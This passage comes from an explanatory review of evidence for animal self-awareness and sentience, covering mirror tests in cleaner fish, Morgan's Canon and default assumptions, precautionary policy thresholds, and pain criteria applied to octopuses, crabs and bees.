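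| Replaced the mirror with a marked fish behind glass | None of 6 scraped |
| Moved the mirror to the other end of the tank | None of 6 attacked the reflection |

The deep injections suggest that a fish with an itchy throat scrapes it with or without a mirror. Since fish with shallow marks scraped only at the mirror, those marks probably didn't itch much. A very faint sensation could still have helped, though, so this doesn't completely answer de Waal's objection.

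The test with a marked neighbour counts against Gallup's suggestion that wrasses scrape their throats to tell other fish about parasites, because they should then do it for a real fish that has one. The results with blue and green marks are harder to interpret. They support Gallup's point that a mark has to look like a parasite, but wrasses may simply have no reason to remove anything else.

In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (2023), Kohda, Bshary and colleagues showed the fish photographs, which don't move. Before the fish had seen a mirror, they attacked pictures of themselves about as often as pictures of strangers. After passing the mirror test, they attacked pictures of strangers about 20 times in five minutes but pictures of themselves only 1.4 times. They also rarely attacked a picture of their own face on a stranger's body (2.1 times),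 but they attacked a stranger's face on their own body 19 times.

The researchers then took eight fish that had never been marked and showed each one a photograph of itself with a brown mark added to the throat. Six scraped their throats. None did so when shown an unmarked photograph of itself or a marked photograph of a familiar fish. This is the best answer to de Waal's objection, because these fish had nothing in their throats to feel. However, one fish made 14 of the 22 scrapes, and three made only one each.

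An animal's quick response to its first mirror can be read as evidence for or against self-recognition. Gallup's chimpanzees that were seeing a mirror for the first time ignored the marks, which he took as a sign that the others had learned to recognise themselves. In the 2022 study, five of nine wrasses scraped their throats within two hours of seeing their first mirror, and the researchers expected sceptics to count this against self-recognition. Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, found that six of nine scraped within two hours, and concluded that the fish must have been self-aware before they ever saw a mirror.

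There was some new evidence for this, as each fish first scraped its throat only after it had stopped making the odd movements that seemed to be tests of the reflection. But if slow learning in chimpanzees and fast learning in fish both count as evidence of self-recognition, it is hard to see what speed of learning would count against it.

Together, the experiments make it likely that a wrasse can connect an image of its face with its own throat. Overlapping teams based in Osaka ran all of them, so replication elsewhere would help.

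### Were the doubts about the fish biased?

Many people who had accepted the mirror test for apes questioned it once a fish passed. Alex Jordan, one of the researchers in the 2019 study, told Quanta Magazine that some scientists didn't want fish in their "secret club". Jordan and his colleagues also warned in the study against changing the criteria after a species has met them. One can check whether critics are applying a double standard by asking whether their objections would also count against a mammal.

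Several critics of the wrasse experiments have raised similar objections to evidence from mammals. Years before those experiments, Gallup, Anderson and Shillito dismissed a claim about self-recognition in tamarin monkeys, partly because the monkeys seemed to be scratching an irritation. De Waal applies his objection about marks the animal can feel to macaques as well. Gallup and Anderson (2020), in *Self-Recognition in Animals*, accept the evidence only for humans and some great apes. Their standard may be too strict, but it excludes dolphins and elephants as well as fish.

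Other objections are less even-handed. A chimpanzee that touches its brow could be pointing out a mark to the chimpanzee in the mirror, but hardly anyone takes that seriously. De Waal wants to see exploratory behaviour that an animal shows only with a mirror, and thinks scraping is too stereotyped to count. Apes can easily meet this standard because they have hands. De Waal himself calls it "rather absurd" to conclude that only animals with hands, trunks or flexible necks can have a self-concept.

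Reiss told Quanta Magazine that "for a claim like this, the evidence has to be much stronger". This is generally sensible, but Daniell had independent grounds for doubting Wedgwood's pyrometer, whereas nobody knew by other means that fish lack self-awareness. People believed they lacked it largely because fish are unlike us and had never passed a test like this one.

The specific objections were mostly legitimate and led to better experiments, but the general reluctance to believe the result was harder to justify. It would also be inconsistent to discount the result when a fish passes the test but not when an ape does. If a wrasse can pass in some simple way, a chimpanzee might be passing in the same way.

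The 2019 study goes further and argues that the same result can't be evidence of self-awareness in one group of animals but not in another. That claim is too strong, because passing the test is associated with having a concept of oneself in humans, and chimpanzees are our close relatives, so a chimpanzee's pass is better evidence than a fish's. But part of that evidence comes from ancestry, so the test itself provides less than people had assumed.

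The pass rates also show how much results depend on the choice of mark. Across the 2019 and 2022 studies, 17 of 18 wrasses passed, compared with about 40% of 97 chimpanzees. This difference is more likely to reflect motivation than self-awareness, because wrasses have a reason to remove a mark that looks like a parasite, whereas chimpanzees have little reason to care about a spot of dye.

### Elephants and sticks

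Similar difficulties affect tests of problem-solving. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler found that chimpanzees could suddenly solve a problem, such as how to reach a hanging banana, without trial and error. Psychologists call this *insight*, though *The irreconcilability of insight* shows that animal researchers define the word in different ways. Elephants did badly on such tasks, which was surprising given their large brains and skill with tools.

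Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011), in *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, gave three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington sticks they could have used to reach fruit. The elephants scratched themselves and hit the walls with the sticks but never used them to get the food. The researchers then hung fruit overhead and added something to stand on. In the seventh session, a seven-year-old male called Kandula rolled a large plastic cube under the branch, stood on it and reached the fruit. He did the same the next day, and later fetched the cube from a passage, where it was out of his sight. When the researchers took the cube away, he used a tractor tyre instead.

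Foerder and colleagues think the sticks were the problem. An elephant smells and feels for food with the tip of its trunk, and when it holds a stick, the tip curls backwards and may close. An elephant reaching for fruit with a stick may be a little like a person searching for something with their eyes shut. The cube left Kandula's trunk free to smell and feel for the fruit.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The two females, aged 33 and 61, had a tub to stand on and their trunks were free, yet neither moved the tub in 28 sessions. As an adolescent, the younger one had several times moved objects and stood on them to reach things. She evidently once had the ability the test was meant to detect, so her failure must have had some other cause. Kandula had played with the cube before and had learned to stand on a tub for examinations, so his solution combined things he already knew.

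Elephants have also done badly on a self-control test in which they must watch a person move food from one place to another. *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) demonstrate inhibitory control in a detour task* points out that elephants depend more on smell, hearing and touch than on sight, and don't follow human pointing. They did better on a self-control test that required them to go around an obstacle.

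### Apes, children and an imaginary human

Researchers often give apes and children the same task and attribute any difference in their performance to species. In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, the psychologists David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins argue that the two groups usually differ in other ways too. The children typically come from Western homes where adults have pointed things out to them since birth, while the apes have grown up in zoos or laboratories. A child may also sit with a parent and face the experimenter directly, while the ape watches through mesh. If the child understands pointing better, the cause might be species, upbringing or the testing conditions.

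Results on the mirror test can depend heavily on procedure. Psychologists who study children usually dab rouge on a toddler's nose, often with the mother there to help, whereas chimpanzees wake from an anaesthetic and have to find the mark alone. *Self-awareness in human and chimpanzee infants* reports that the mother's help seems to improve children's performance, perhaps by prompting them to say their own names. When researchers used comparable procedures and standards, chimpanzee and human infants did about equally well.

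This doesn't show that adult apes and adult humans have the same abilities, or that better testing would remove every difference. To fully separate the effects of species from those of upbringing, researchers would have to raise some children as laboratory apes live, which would be unethical. They can raise apes among people, but such apes are few and unusual. Matching the test conditions is much easier, and a study that doesn't do so provides little evidence about differences between species.

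Comparisons can also mislead when people overestimate humans. In 2013, the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined *anthropofabulation* for the habit of measuring animals against an exaggerated picture of human performance. The term combines anthropocentrism with confabulation, which means sincerely making things up.

Buckner recommends a rule from the philosopher David Hume, that an explanation of something humans and animals both do should apply to both. People who have a sudden idea are usually recombining things they already know, so the fact that Kandula had handled the cube before doesn't rule out insight. Humans can't observe other minds directly either and have to rely on cues such as gaze direction, so a chimpanzee that responds to where a rival is looking may still understand what the rival sees. Researchers can use Hume's rule alongside Morgan's Canon, which is meant to prevent overrating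 the animal, to avoid overrating the human it is compared with.

It is also easy to exaggerate what passing the mirror test shows. Gallup associates self-recognition with the ability to contemplate one's own death, but people usually recognise themselves in a mirror without thinking about death. About 35% of human infants still fail the test at 18 months, and some people never pass it.

### From intelligence to experience

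People who conclude from a test that an animal feels little first infer from its score that it has limited intelligence, and then infer from its limited intelligence that it has little or no experience. Everything so far in this section concerns the first inference, but even a perfect intelligence test would not show whether the second is valid.

Gallup himself distinguishes having an experience from being aware of having it, and the mirror test is about that awareness. An animal could fail the test and still feel pain, just as a one-year-old who can't recognise herself in a mirror still feels pain when she bumps her head.

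The best argument for treating intelligence as some evidence of experience starts from the human experiments described earlier, in which people seem to need awareness for certain kinds of learning. Kandula had to remember a cube he couldn't see and use it in a way he hadn't before, and elephants are unlikely to have evolved a specific reflex for this. If consciousness helps animals combine information and deal with new problems, an animal that does this well is more likely to be conscious. This argument relies on the assumption about nonconscious creatures that Browning and Veit question, but its defenders only need to show that the evidence makes consciousness more likely.

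Even among humans, intelligence and feeling don't always go together. Babies can't solve the problems that adults can, and some people with profound intellectual disabilities never recognise their own reflections, yet we have no doubt that both can suffer. Pain in particular doesn't seem to require much intelligence. Intelligence may also be possible without feeling. Ye (2025), in *Anthropocentrism*, observes that large language models now behave in ways that people once took as signs of consciousness, but holds that they are not conscious.

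Ye asserts this without showing it, and nobody can check. Even if it is true, language models could have picked up the outward signs of consciousness from the enormous amounts of human writing they learned from, whereas Kandula couldn't have. The example therefore weakens the inference to consciousness from intelligence in general more than the inference from an animal's problem-solving.

Babies are a stronger example, but only for low scores. They can do badly on these tests and still feel a great deal, so a poor score is very weak evidence against experience. A good score may still be evidence for experience, but how strong it is depends on which ability the animal has shown and on whether creatures without experience could have that ability too, which nobody knows. Even if a cleaner wrasse passes the mirror test and the larger fish it cleans would all fail, that gives us hardly any reason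 to think that a hook would hurt the wrasse more.

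## Is it safer to assume that an animal has no experience until shown otherwise?

When nobody can say how strongly a test result counts for or against experience, people's conclusions depend heavily on what they assumed beforehand. Many scientists assume an animal has no experience until someone shows otherwise, and they regard this as the cautious choice. They often cite Morgan's Canon, the rule Conwy Lloyd Morgan published in 1894.

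### What Morgan meant

Morgan wrote that we must never explain an action by "a higher psychical faculty" if we can explain it by "one which stands lower in the psychological scale". His terrier Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him do it by accident and then get better at it over many attempts, so trial and error was enough to explain it, though a visitor might have thought that Tony understood latches.

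Morgan hardly needed the Canon to interpret Tony's behaviour, because he had watched the dog learn it. The Canon matters when nobody has seen the animal learn and both explanations fit its behaviour.

Morgan didn't doubt that animals have minds. He thought researchers had to examine their own minds first and then reason by analogy to those of animals. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), a commentary in the *Journal of Comparative Psychology*, reports that he later marvelled at a wasp using a pebble as a hammer. He also accepted that a species might be using higher mental processes if it had shown independent signs of high intelligence. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, one historian thinks Morgan came to defend the Canon on evolutionary grounds. Evolution can make the minds of two species very different, so similar behaviour needn't have similar causes.

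When a higher and a lower explanation fit the evidence equally well, Morgan's canon could mean that researchers should accept the lower one, or only that they should not yet accept the higher one, as Fitzpatrick points out in *Against Morgan's Canon*. Morgan used it both ways. The philosopher Peter Carruthers used it in the first, stronger sense when he concluded, at least provisionally, that animals don't monitor their own mental states, because simpler processes could explain the experiments that seemed to show that they do. Fitzpatrick calls this "armchair denialism", because it lets someone reject an ability just by thinking of another explanation.

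The Canon ranks abilities, and it isn't clear where feelings belong in the ranking. Dacey's *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias* describes a photograph of Ham, a chimpanzee on his way to a space launch in 1961. Ham seems to be smiling with excitement, but chimpanzees make this face when they are afraid. Happiness takes no more intelligence than fear, so the Canon couldn't have corrected this mistake. Using the Canon to argue against pain in crabs requires assuming that a mechanism that involves pain ranks higher than one that does the same job painlessly.

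### Is the lower explanation simpler?

Morgan did not defend his Canon as a case of Ockham's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better, other things being equal, although others often do. He warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth", and thought the simplest course was usually to explain an animal's behaviour as we would explain a person's.

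"Lower" is also hard to define. Morgan meant lower on a scale of evolutionary development, and critics such as the philosopher Tobias Starzak object that nobody has given the ranking an operational definition. Fitzpatrick thinks a rough ranking by sophistication makes sense, with reflexes below planning, and thinking about food below thinking about one's own thoughts. But a less sophisticated process doesn't always give a simpler explanation, because explaining a clever act by simple learning may require extra assumptions about the animal's past.

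The philosopher Elliott Sober and the primatologist Frans de Waal point out that simplicity can even favour the explanation that credits an animal with higher mental abilities. Suppose chimpanzees and humans comfort distressed companions in the same way. If chimpanzees do it by a simpler mechanism than humans, evolution must have produced two mechanisms for the same behaviour. If both species use the same mechanism, it may have evolved only once, in their common ancestor six to eight million years ago.

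The argument from counting evolutionary changes is good for chimpanzees but much weaker for crabs. Our lineage split from that of crabs more than 550 million years ago, so similar behaviour has had plenty of time to evolve separately. The argument therefore gives us little reason to think that a crab leaves its shell for the same reason a person would leave a burning house.

A better defence is that lower processes are more common. Nearly all vertebrates and several invertebrates learn by association, so before looking at the evidence we might expect association to be a likelier explanation for a given behaviour than a rarer ability. Fitzpatrick accepts this argument in particular cases, such as fruit flies, whose tiny brains probably can't monitor their own states. But he rejects it as a general rule, because nobody knows how common the higher abilities are. The problem is worse for experience,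 since nobody knows whether most animals that avoid harm feel pain when they do so.

The Canon still has defenders. The Open Encyclopedia suggests a limited version, in which researchers who already know that a species learns by association should rule out that explanation of its behaviour before crediting it with anything more sophisticated. Sober has also partly defended Morgan. *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon* (Clatterbuck and Sober, 2025) rejects the usual view among philosophers that Morgan's own argument for the rule was fatally flawed.

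### Two ways to be wrong

The other usual defence of favouring the lower explanation is that it is a cautious way to correct for people's tendency to see human-like minds in animals. Fitzpatrick replies that researchers could correct for this by staying neutral. Psychologists have also made the opposite mistake. For much of the twentieth century, they assumed that conditioning explained all animal behaviour, although they had no direct evidence that it did.

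Too much caution can also prevent discoveries. Karl von Frisch needed decades to establish that honeybees tell one another where food is by dancing. Throughout that time, he could have explained their behaviour by a simpler ability, following the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch would never have discovered the dance language if he had accepted that explanation.

Scientists sometimes justify the cautious default by comparing it to a *null hypothesis*, the statement that a statistical test tries to reject. In the hermit crab experiments, a null hypothesis would be that the kind of shell makes no difference to the voltage at which crabs leave it. Researchers reject it if the difference they find is too large to attribute to chance. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a *Type I error*, and failing to reject a false one is a *Type II error*. Psychology students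 learn early that Type I errors are worse.

In *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, Andrews and Huss argue that this lesson doesn't support assuming that animals lack an ability. If the null hypothesis is that they lack it, a researcher who wrongly fails to reject it has only missed a truth. But sceptics often go on to claim that animals do lack the ability. If the animals have it, that claim is false, an error that Andrews and Huss call Type-IIA.

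| What the researcher says | If the animals have the ability | If they lack it |
|---|---|---|
| They have it | Correct | Type I error |
| Nothing either way | Type II error | No error |
| They lack it | Type-IIA error | Correct |

They cite a paper in which Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli write that a human way of reinterpreting the world "evolved in only one lineage – ours". A sceptic can avoid this kind of error by staying agnostic, which is consistent but isn't the same as assuming that animals have no experience.

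A deeper problem with the comparison is that it treats two kinds of hypothesis as the same. Dacey's *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology* distinguishes statistical hypotheses, which concern the measurements, from substantive ones, which might explain them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* adds that a statistical null hypothesis gets its special status from how statistical tests work, and that a substantive one needs some other justification. The crab experiments gave good reason to reject the statistical hypothesis that shells make no difference, but they could never have rejected the substantive hypothesis that crabs feel nothing, because it is compatible with any voltage.

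If no observation can show that an animal has experience, then assuming it has none "until shown otherwise" means assuming so permanently, and the choice of default determines the conclusion. The same objection applies to assuming that animals *are* conscious until someone shows that they aren't.

### Doing without a default

In *Experiment and Animal Minds* (2015), the philosopher Irina Mikhalevich recommends keeping defaults but choosing whichever hypothesis has the best evidence so far, however complicated it is. Dacey objects that a hypothesis then gets the same privilege whether it is ahead "by an inch or a mile". A researcher would treat a hypothesis that is 51% likely the same as one that is 99% likely.

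Dacey would have no default, and would compare every explanation with all the evidence. Fitzpatrick defends a similar rule, *evidentialism*, under which researchers should not endorse an explanation unless the evidence favours it over its rivals, whether these involve higher or lower mental processes. Dacey agrees, but thinks this isn't enough, because people's judgements about how much evidence they need can also be biased.

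He therefore treats anthropomorphism as a cognitive bias, an unconscious habit of reading animals as if they were people. The habit is sometimes right, and its errors don't always make animals seem cleverer than they are. Telling people to avoid a bias may not help. In one experiment, participants glimpsed a Black or a white face and then said whether an object was a tool or a weapon. Those told to avoid using race made more racially biased errors than those told nothing. In another, bias fell among participants who planned to think "safe" whenever they saw a Black face, but not among those who planned to think "accurate".

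Dacey suspects that the Canon works like the unsuccessful instructions. He proposes checklists of rival explanations and known mistakes, such as forgetting that an animal's impressive performance took hundreds of practice trials. He admits that the checklists need testing. Judging an object after a glimpse of a face is also very different from spending months on an experiment. Even a perfect checklist would only remind researchers that a crab could make its trade-offs without pain, and wouldn't help them work out how likely that is. Evidentialism has a similar limit, because researchers will never reach a conclusion if the evidence never favours either explanation.

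In the mid-1980s Gordon Burghardt, who worked on the reviews of blind scoring described earlier, introduced *critical anthropomorphism*. Researchers using this approach imagine themselves in the animal's place to think of hypotheses, drawing on what they know about its senses, surroundings and evolution. Burghardt and Jesús Rivas used it to study why female anacondas grow larger than males.

The psychologist Clive Wynne objects that this is still unscientific. Burghardt replies that it is a way to find hypotheses, which researchers then have to test. This is a good answer when the hypothesis is about behaviour, because a sound test works wherever the idea came from. It is less helpful when the hypothesis is about experience, because someone who imagines being a shocked crab might correctly predict what it will do and still be wrong that it feels pain. Imagination may also miss what humans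 lack, a danger that Rivas and Burghardt themselves call "anthropomorphism by omission".

Perhaps individual researchers don't need to be unbiased. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* argues that the field gains most when researchers with opposite biases compete, each following their own hunches. This could work well for tool use, where experiments can eventually show who was right, but the competition over whether animals have experience might never end.

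### Assuming that every animal is conscious

In 2024 the philosopher Kristin Andrews proposed reversing the usual default and assuming that all animals are conscious. She thinks we can't reliably tell which animals are conscious without a secure theory of consciousness, and that we won't get one by studying mainly humans and animals like us. In *New paper in Mind & Language*, she therefore recommends asking *how* animals are conscious instead of which ones are.

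Part of her reason is that studying consciousness only in humans can't show which of its features are essential (the "n = 1" problem). Closer To Truth's *Consciousness without complex brains* reports that she also thinks studying simple animals would simplify the research.

Andrews doesn't mean the assumption that animals are conscious to be permanent. In *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, a post about a public declaration, Andrews writes that further study might show that some species are not conscious.

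Suppose scientists assumed that nematode worms are conscious and built a theory around what worms and humans have in common. If worms feel nothing, the theory would be wrong from the start, and it would still classify them as conscious. Andrews could reply that theories based only on humans can make the opposite mistake, by treating something peculiar to humans as essential to consciousness. That is true, and it is a good reason to study worms. But researchers could study them without assuming anything about whether they are conscious, for example by working out what each theory implies about them.

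### Birch's middle course

In *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, Birch (2025) presents the dispute as a conversation between three characters. Credulus thinks it is obvious that animals have feelings and sees no need for scientific proof. Skepticus thinks no amount of evidence will be enough. Moderus, who represents the middle position that Birch favours, wants evidence but not certainty.

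Moderus argues that we should judge animals as we judge other people. We believe that other people are conscious because this is the best explanation of what they do and say. A dog chasing a ball behaves as if it were excited, and the best explanation is that it is excited. We would have to assume a large difference between dogs and ourselves, without a reason, to say that the dog has only an unconscious counterpart of excitement.

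Skepticus replies that science is stricter, accepting a cause only if it is independently known to exist and to be able to produce the effect. Darwin, for example, first showed what selective breeding can do, and only then used selection to explain the origin of species. Nobody has shown in this way that feelings cause behaviour, and some philosophers think they don't. Moderus answers that he went back to the Musée d'Orsay because he had enjoyed an earlier visit. Skepticus considers such personal evidence inadmissible, but Moderus would accept it as a tentative starting point.

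Moderus has the stronger argument about dogs. Refusing to count anything people know from their own experience would rule out most of the evidence that consciousness exists. People can be wrong about why they acted, as the experiments with masked faces suggest, but that is a reason to check such evidence rather than ignore it. The argument is less convincing for crabs, whose brains are very different from ours, so a sceptic only has to argue that the difference matters. How well "it hurts" explains a crab's behaviour depends on which differences matter for feeling, and nobody knows which ones do.

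### Different assumptions for different purposes

Some of these disagreements may arise because people want a default assumption for different purposes. In *Everything and nothing is conscious*, Sebo (2026) distinguishes four purposes and expects the best assumption to vary between them.

| Purpose | What a good assumption does | Which way it tends to lean |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific theory | Fits the evidence and arguments | Towards fewer conscious beings |
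| Scientific practice | Leads to new questions and discoveries | Often towards more |
| Ethical theory | Balances the harms of both kinds of error | Towards more |
| Ethical practice | Is one that people will actually follow | Sometimes towards fewer |

On this view, Andrews's proposal could be good scientific practice even if some animals are not conscious. Sebo agrees that it would raise useful questions, but adds that researchers also need simple, testable assumptions. These aims may all favour assuming consciousness in animals with nervous systems and complex cognition, but they may conflict in the case of sponges, which have no neurons.

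In scientific theory, Sebo prefers probabilities to a simple yes or no. For beings that seem relevantly similar to those we know are conscious, he suggests starting at, say, 25%, 50% or 75%, or with a range such as 10% to 90%. Suppose one person starts at 10% for a crab and another at 90%, and both think that 90% of conscious creatures and 30% of nonconscious ones would make trade-offs. If they learn that the crab makes trade-offs, the first moves to 25% and the second to about 96%. Both have updated correctly, but they still disagree, mainly because they started from different probabilities.

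Sebo admits that people will confuse the four kinds of assumption. A scientist who keeps saying "let's suppose that all animals are conscious" may convince listeners that they are. Simple rules for ethical practice could cause the same confusion. As an example of a rule that people could remember, Sebo gives 90% for mammals, 80% for birds and 60% for the group that includes octopuses, squid, crabs and shrimp. If such figures appeared in a policy document, many readers would take them for measurements.

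People could also misuse these distinctions. A fishing company, for example, might defend a harsh practice by citing the assumption that suits scientific theory, although Sebo would say that decisions about how to treat fish require a different assumption.

### Believing and acting

Birch's Skepticus says that someone who doubts that animals have feelings can still err on the side of caution when deciding how to treat them, and even Credulus could accept this.

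Suppose a government is deciding whether to make companies stun crabs before killing them. If crabs feel nothing, stunning them is a needless expense, *c*. If crabs can suffer and the government does not require stunning, the loss is *h*, the suffering that stunning would have prevented minus the cost of stunning. Let *p* be the probability that crabs can suffer. The expected loss from requiring stunning is (1 − *p*) × *c*, and the expected loss from not requiring it is *p* × *h*. Requiring it is better when *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *h*).

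If *h* is nine times *c*, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The government should then require stunning if it puts the chance that crabs can suffer above 10%, even if it thinks they probably feel nothing.

| Probability that crabs can suffer | Expected cost of requiring stunning | Expected cost of not requiring it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95*c* | 0.45*c* | Don't require it |
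| 20% | 0.80*c* | 1.80*c* | Require it |
| 90% | 0.10*c* | 8.10*c* | Require it |

A minister who thinks there is a 20% chance that crabs feel pain and one who thinks the chance is 90% should vote the same way, even though they disagree strongly. The rule can't settle their disagreement, because it uses the probability but doesn't estimate it. If someone invented a stunner that cost half as much, the threshold would fall to about 5%, but crabs would be no more likely to feel pain.

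Birch's *Animal Cognition and Human Values* (2018) proposes a related approach for scientists who advise governments. It argues that the burden of proof for saying that an animal has a mental state should depend on how being wrong would affect the animal's welfare. This makes sense as a guide to policy, but it could mislead the public. If a scientist needs only a 10% probability to announce that crabs feel pain, listeners will think the evidence is much stronger than it is. It would be clearer to say that there is perhaps a 20% chance that crabs feel pain, and that this is enough to justify stunning them.

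The rule allows only full protection or none, so an animal with an 11% chance of being conscious is fully protected and one with a 9% chance gets no protection. Sebo describes an alternative that multiplies the probability that an animal is conscious by how much it could suffer if it were. If ants have a 10% chance of being conscious and could suffer a tenth as much as humans, the worst ant pain would count for about 1% of the worst human pain. This avoids the sudden jump, but it requires estimates of two quantities that nobody can measure, while the rule requires only one.

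Both methods give strange results when the possible suffering is enormous. If *h* is a million times *c*, the threshold falls to about one in a million, and it becomes hard to exclude anything, even plants. Protection also takes effort as well as money, and that effort could have gone to animals that are much more likely to suffer. In *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle*, Birch (2017) therefore combines caution with a burden of proof, requiring statistically significant evidence of at least one credible sign of sentience.

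The philosopher Rachael Brown objects that this demands too much, given the kind of evidence researchers usually have. Her worry is most serious for animals nobody has studied, because they would fail the requirement whether or not they can suffer. In practice, the law would assume that they can't.

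## Which criteria have been used on animals, and what did they find?

Applying Birch's precautionary rule requires deciding what counts as a credible sign of sentience. In 2021 the British government needed a list of such signs because it was considering whether its welfare laws should cover cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses) and decapods (including crabs, lobsters, crayfish and shrimps). In *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) used more than 300 studies to judge these animals against eight criteria.

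The eight criteria all concern pain and similar feelings, as do most experiments on these animals. Other researchers have looked for consciousness in how animals learn, in differences between what they can do and what they report, and in the activity of their neurons.

### Eight signs of pain

An influential list from 1991 counted any response that worked like a human's response to pain as evidence of pain. Birch and colleagues thought this was too easy to satisfy. Someone who touches a hot stove starts to pull away before it hurts, so the pain can't have started the movement, and an animal with the same reflex might feel nothing. They therefore looked for behaviour that a reflex couldn't produce, and for a nervous system that could combine information from different senses.

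The table shows how confident they were that three groups of animals met each criterion. *Nociceptors* are receptors that respond to damaging or nearly damaging stimuli, such as extreme heat.

| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | Hermit crabs and relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has nociceptors | Very high | High | High |
| Has brain regions that integrate information from different senses | Very high | Very high | Very high |
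| Has connections between the two | High | Low | Low |
| Responds differently to harm when given painkillers or similar drugs | High | Very high | Low |
| Trades off harm against reward | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Protects or tends the injured part of its body | Very high | Very high | High |
| Learns by association to predict or avoid harm | Very high | High | Low |
| Values pain relief when injured | High | Very low | Very low |
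| **Criteria met with high or very high confidence** | **7** | **5** | **3** |

Meeting seven or eight criteria counts as "very strong" evidence that an animal is sentient, five or six as "strong", three or four as "substantial", and two as "some" evidence. If an animal meets one or none, its sentience is rated "unknown or unlikely".

Low confidence means the evidence is thin or poor, not that the animal probably lacks the feature. Birch and colleagues never had high confidence that a group failed a criterion. Penaeid shrimps, which people farm for food, and nautiluses each met only one criterion, but hardly anyone has studied them. The grades therefore partly reflect how much scientists have studied each animal.

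Birch and colleagues call the grading scheme a rule of thumb. They didn't give the criteria numerical weights, because the weights would be partly arbitrary. But counting the criteria weights them equally, even though Birch and colleagues consider valuing pain relief particularly compelling evidence and having nociceptors weak evidence. Nociceptors, integrative brain regions and connections between the two are separate criteria, and an animal with the connections must also have the other two. It could therefore meet three criteria, enough for "substantial evidence", through its anatomy alone.

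A negative result on the drug criterion can be hard to interpret. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, injected acetic acid into one leg of each crab. The crabs rubbed the leg and held it off the floor, and some cast it off. Morphine changed their behaviour in other ways but didn't reduce these responses. Perhaps the crabs weren't in pain, or perhaps morphine doesn't relieve pain in crabs. The 1991 list specifically required receptors for opioids, the group of drugs that includes morphine. Birch and colleagues dropped this requirement because other chemicals may regulate pain in invertebrates.

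### An octopus that seeks relief

The evidence that octopuses value pain relief comes from a 2021 experiment by the neuroscientist Robyn Crook. Her tank had a spotted chamber at one end and a striped chamber at the other, and she first recorded which one each octopus preferred. She then injected acetic acid into one of the octopus's arms and confined it in that chamber. When it could choose again, it avoided the chamber.

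Other octopuses received the acid and spent time in their preferred chamber, but were then injected with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and spent 20 minutes in the other chamber. They came to prefer the chamber where the lidocaine had taken effect. Octopuses given salt water instead of acid showed no such preference, so the drug wasn't pleasant in itself. Each group had seven or eight animals.

The pain researcher Edgar Walters told Scientific American's *Octopus 'Teachers' Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain* that Crook's experiment was more careful than any earlier work of its kind on an invertebrate. But Schnell, Browning and colleagues point out in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, which updates part of their 2021 review, that the experiment lacked a control group given acid and then salt water instead of lidocaine. Even if the lidocaine had done nothing, an octopus that had learned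 to avoid the chamber where its arm stung would still have spent more time at the other end of the tank. Without that control group, Crook couldn't tell how much of the preference was due to relief.

Because of this, Schnell and colleagues have only medium confidence that octopuses value pain relief. In the published version, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), octopuses meet six criteria instead of seven, so the evidence for their sentience is now "strong" instead of "very strong". Cuttlefish rose from four criteria to six, partly because of a study in which young cuttlefish brushed their arms over the spot where experimenters had injected acid.

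Even with the extra control, a sceptic could explain the octopuses' choices without mentioning feelings. Signals from the injured arm might lower the value the brain assigns to the octopus's current location, and an end to those signals might raise it. The octopus would then learn to choose the second chamber whether or not it had felt pain. Tests with lidocaine can't rule this out, because the drug blocks the signals in the arm before they reach the brain. Schnell and colleagues suggest that testing a drug that acts on the brain itself would give better evidence that the animal wants a feeling to stop.

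Experiments that remove part of the brain also leave open whether an animal feels pain. *Designing Brains for Pain* describes blinded octopuses that learned by touch to reject an object after getting electric shocks for picking it up. After surgeons removed the upper part of the brain, octopuses kept accepting the object despite the shocks. This shows that the learning depends on that part of the brain, but an octopus that can't learn from a shock might still feel it.

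### Bees that put up with heat

Researchers study trade-offs because an animal that weighs harm against reward must compare two very different things, and in humans pain and pleasure seem to help with that comparison. The hermit crabs that weighed shocks against shells are the best-known example among invertebrates. But a crab in a shell senses both the shell and the shock when it chooses, so one sensation might simply weaken the response to the other. Something like this happens even in sea anemones, which have no central nervous system but can suppress a reflex when another anemone is nearby.

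*Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment designed to get round this problem. The researchers let 41 bumblebees, one at a time, into an arena with four feeders marked by colour. Two of the feeders always held a 40% sugar solution. The other two held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. The bees first fed with all four feeders at room temperature. The researchers then heated the two feeders that always held the 40% solution to 55 °C.

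When all four feeders held 40% sugar, heating two of them reduced their share of feeding visits from 50% to about 30%, so the bees disliked the heat. But when the cool feeders held weaker solutions, bees went to the hot ones more often. The sweetness of the other feeders affected the bees' choices more when the better feeders were hot than when they were cool. This last result is the one that shows a trade-off, and the evidence for it is only moderate (*P* = 0.039, from 32 bees).

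Bees can't tell how strong a sugar solution is without tasting it. At first they landed on feeders without feeding an average of 2.45 times per trip, but by the last trip they did so only 1.09 times, so they had evidently learned which colours or positions to choose. This means they were comparing remembered heat with remembered sugar, and the comparison must have happened in the brain, not at the feet or mouth.

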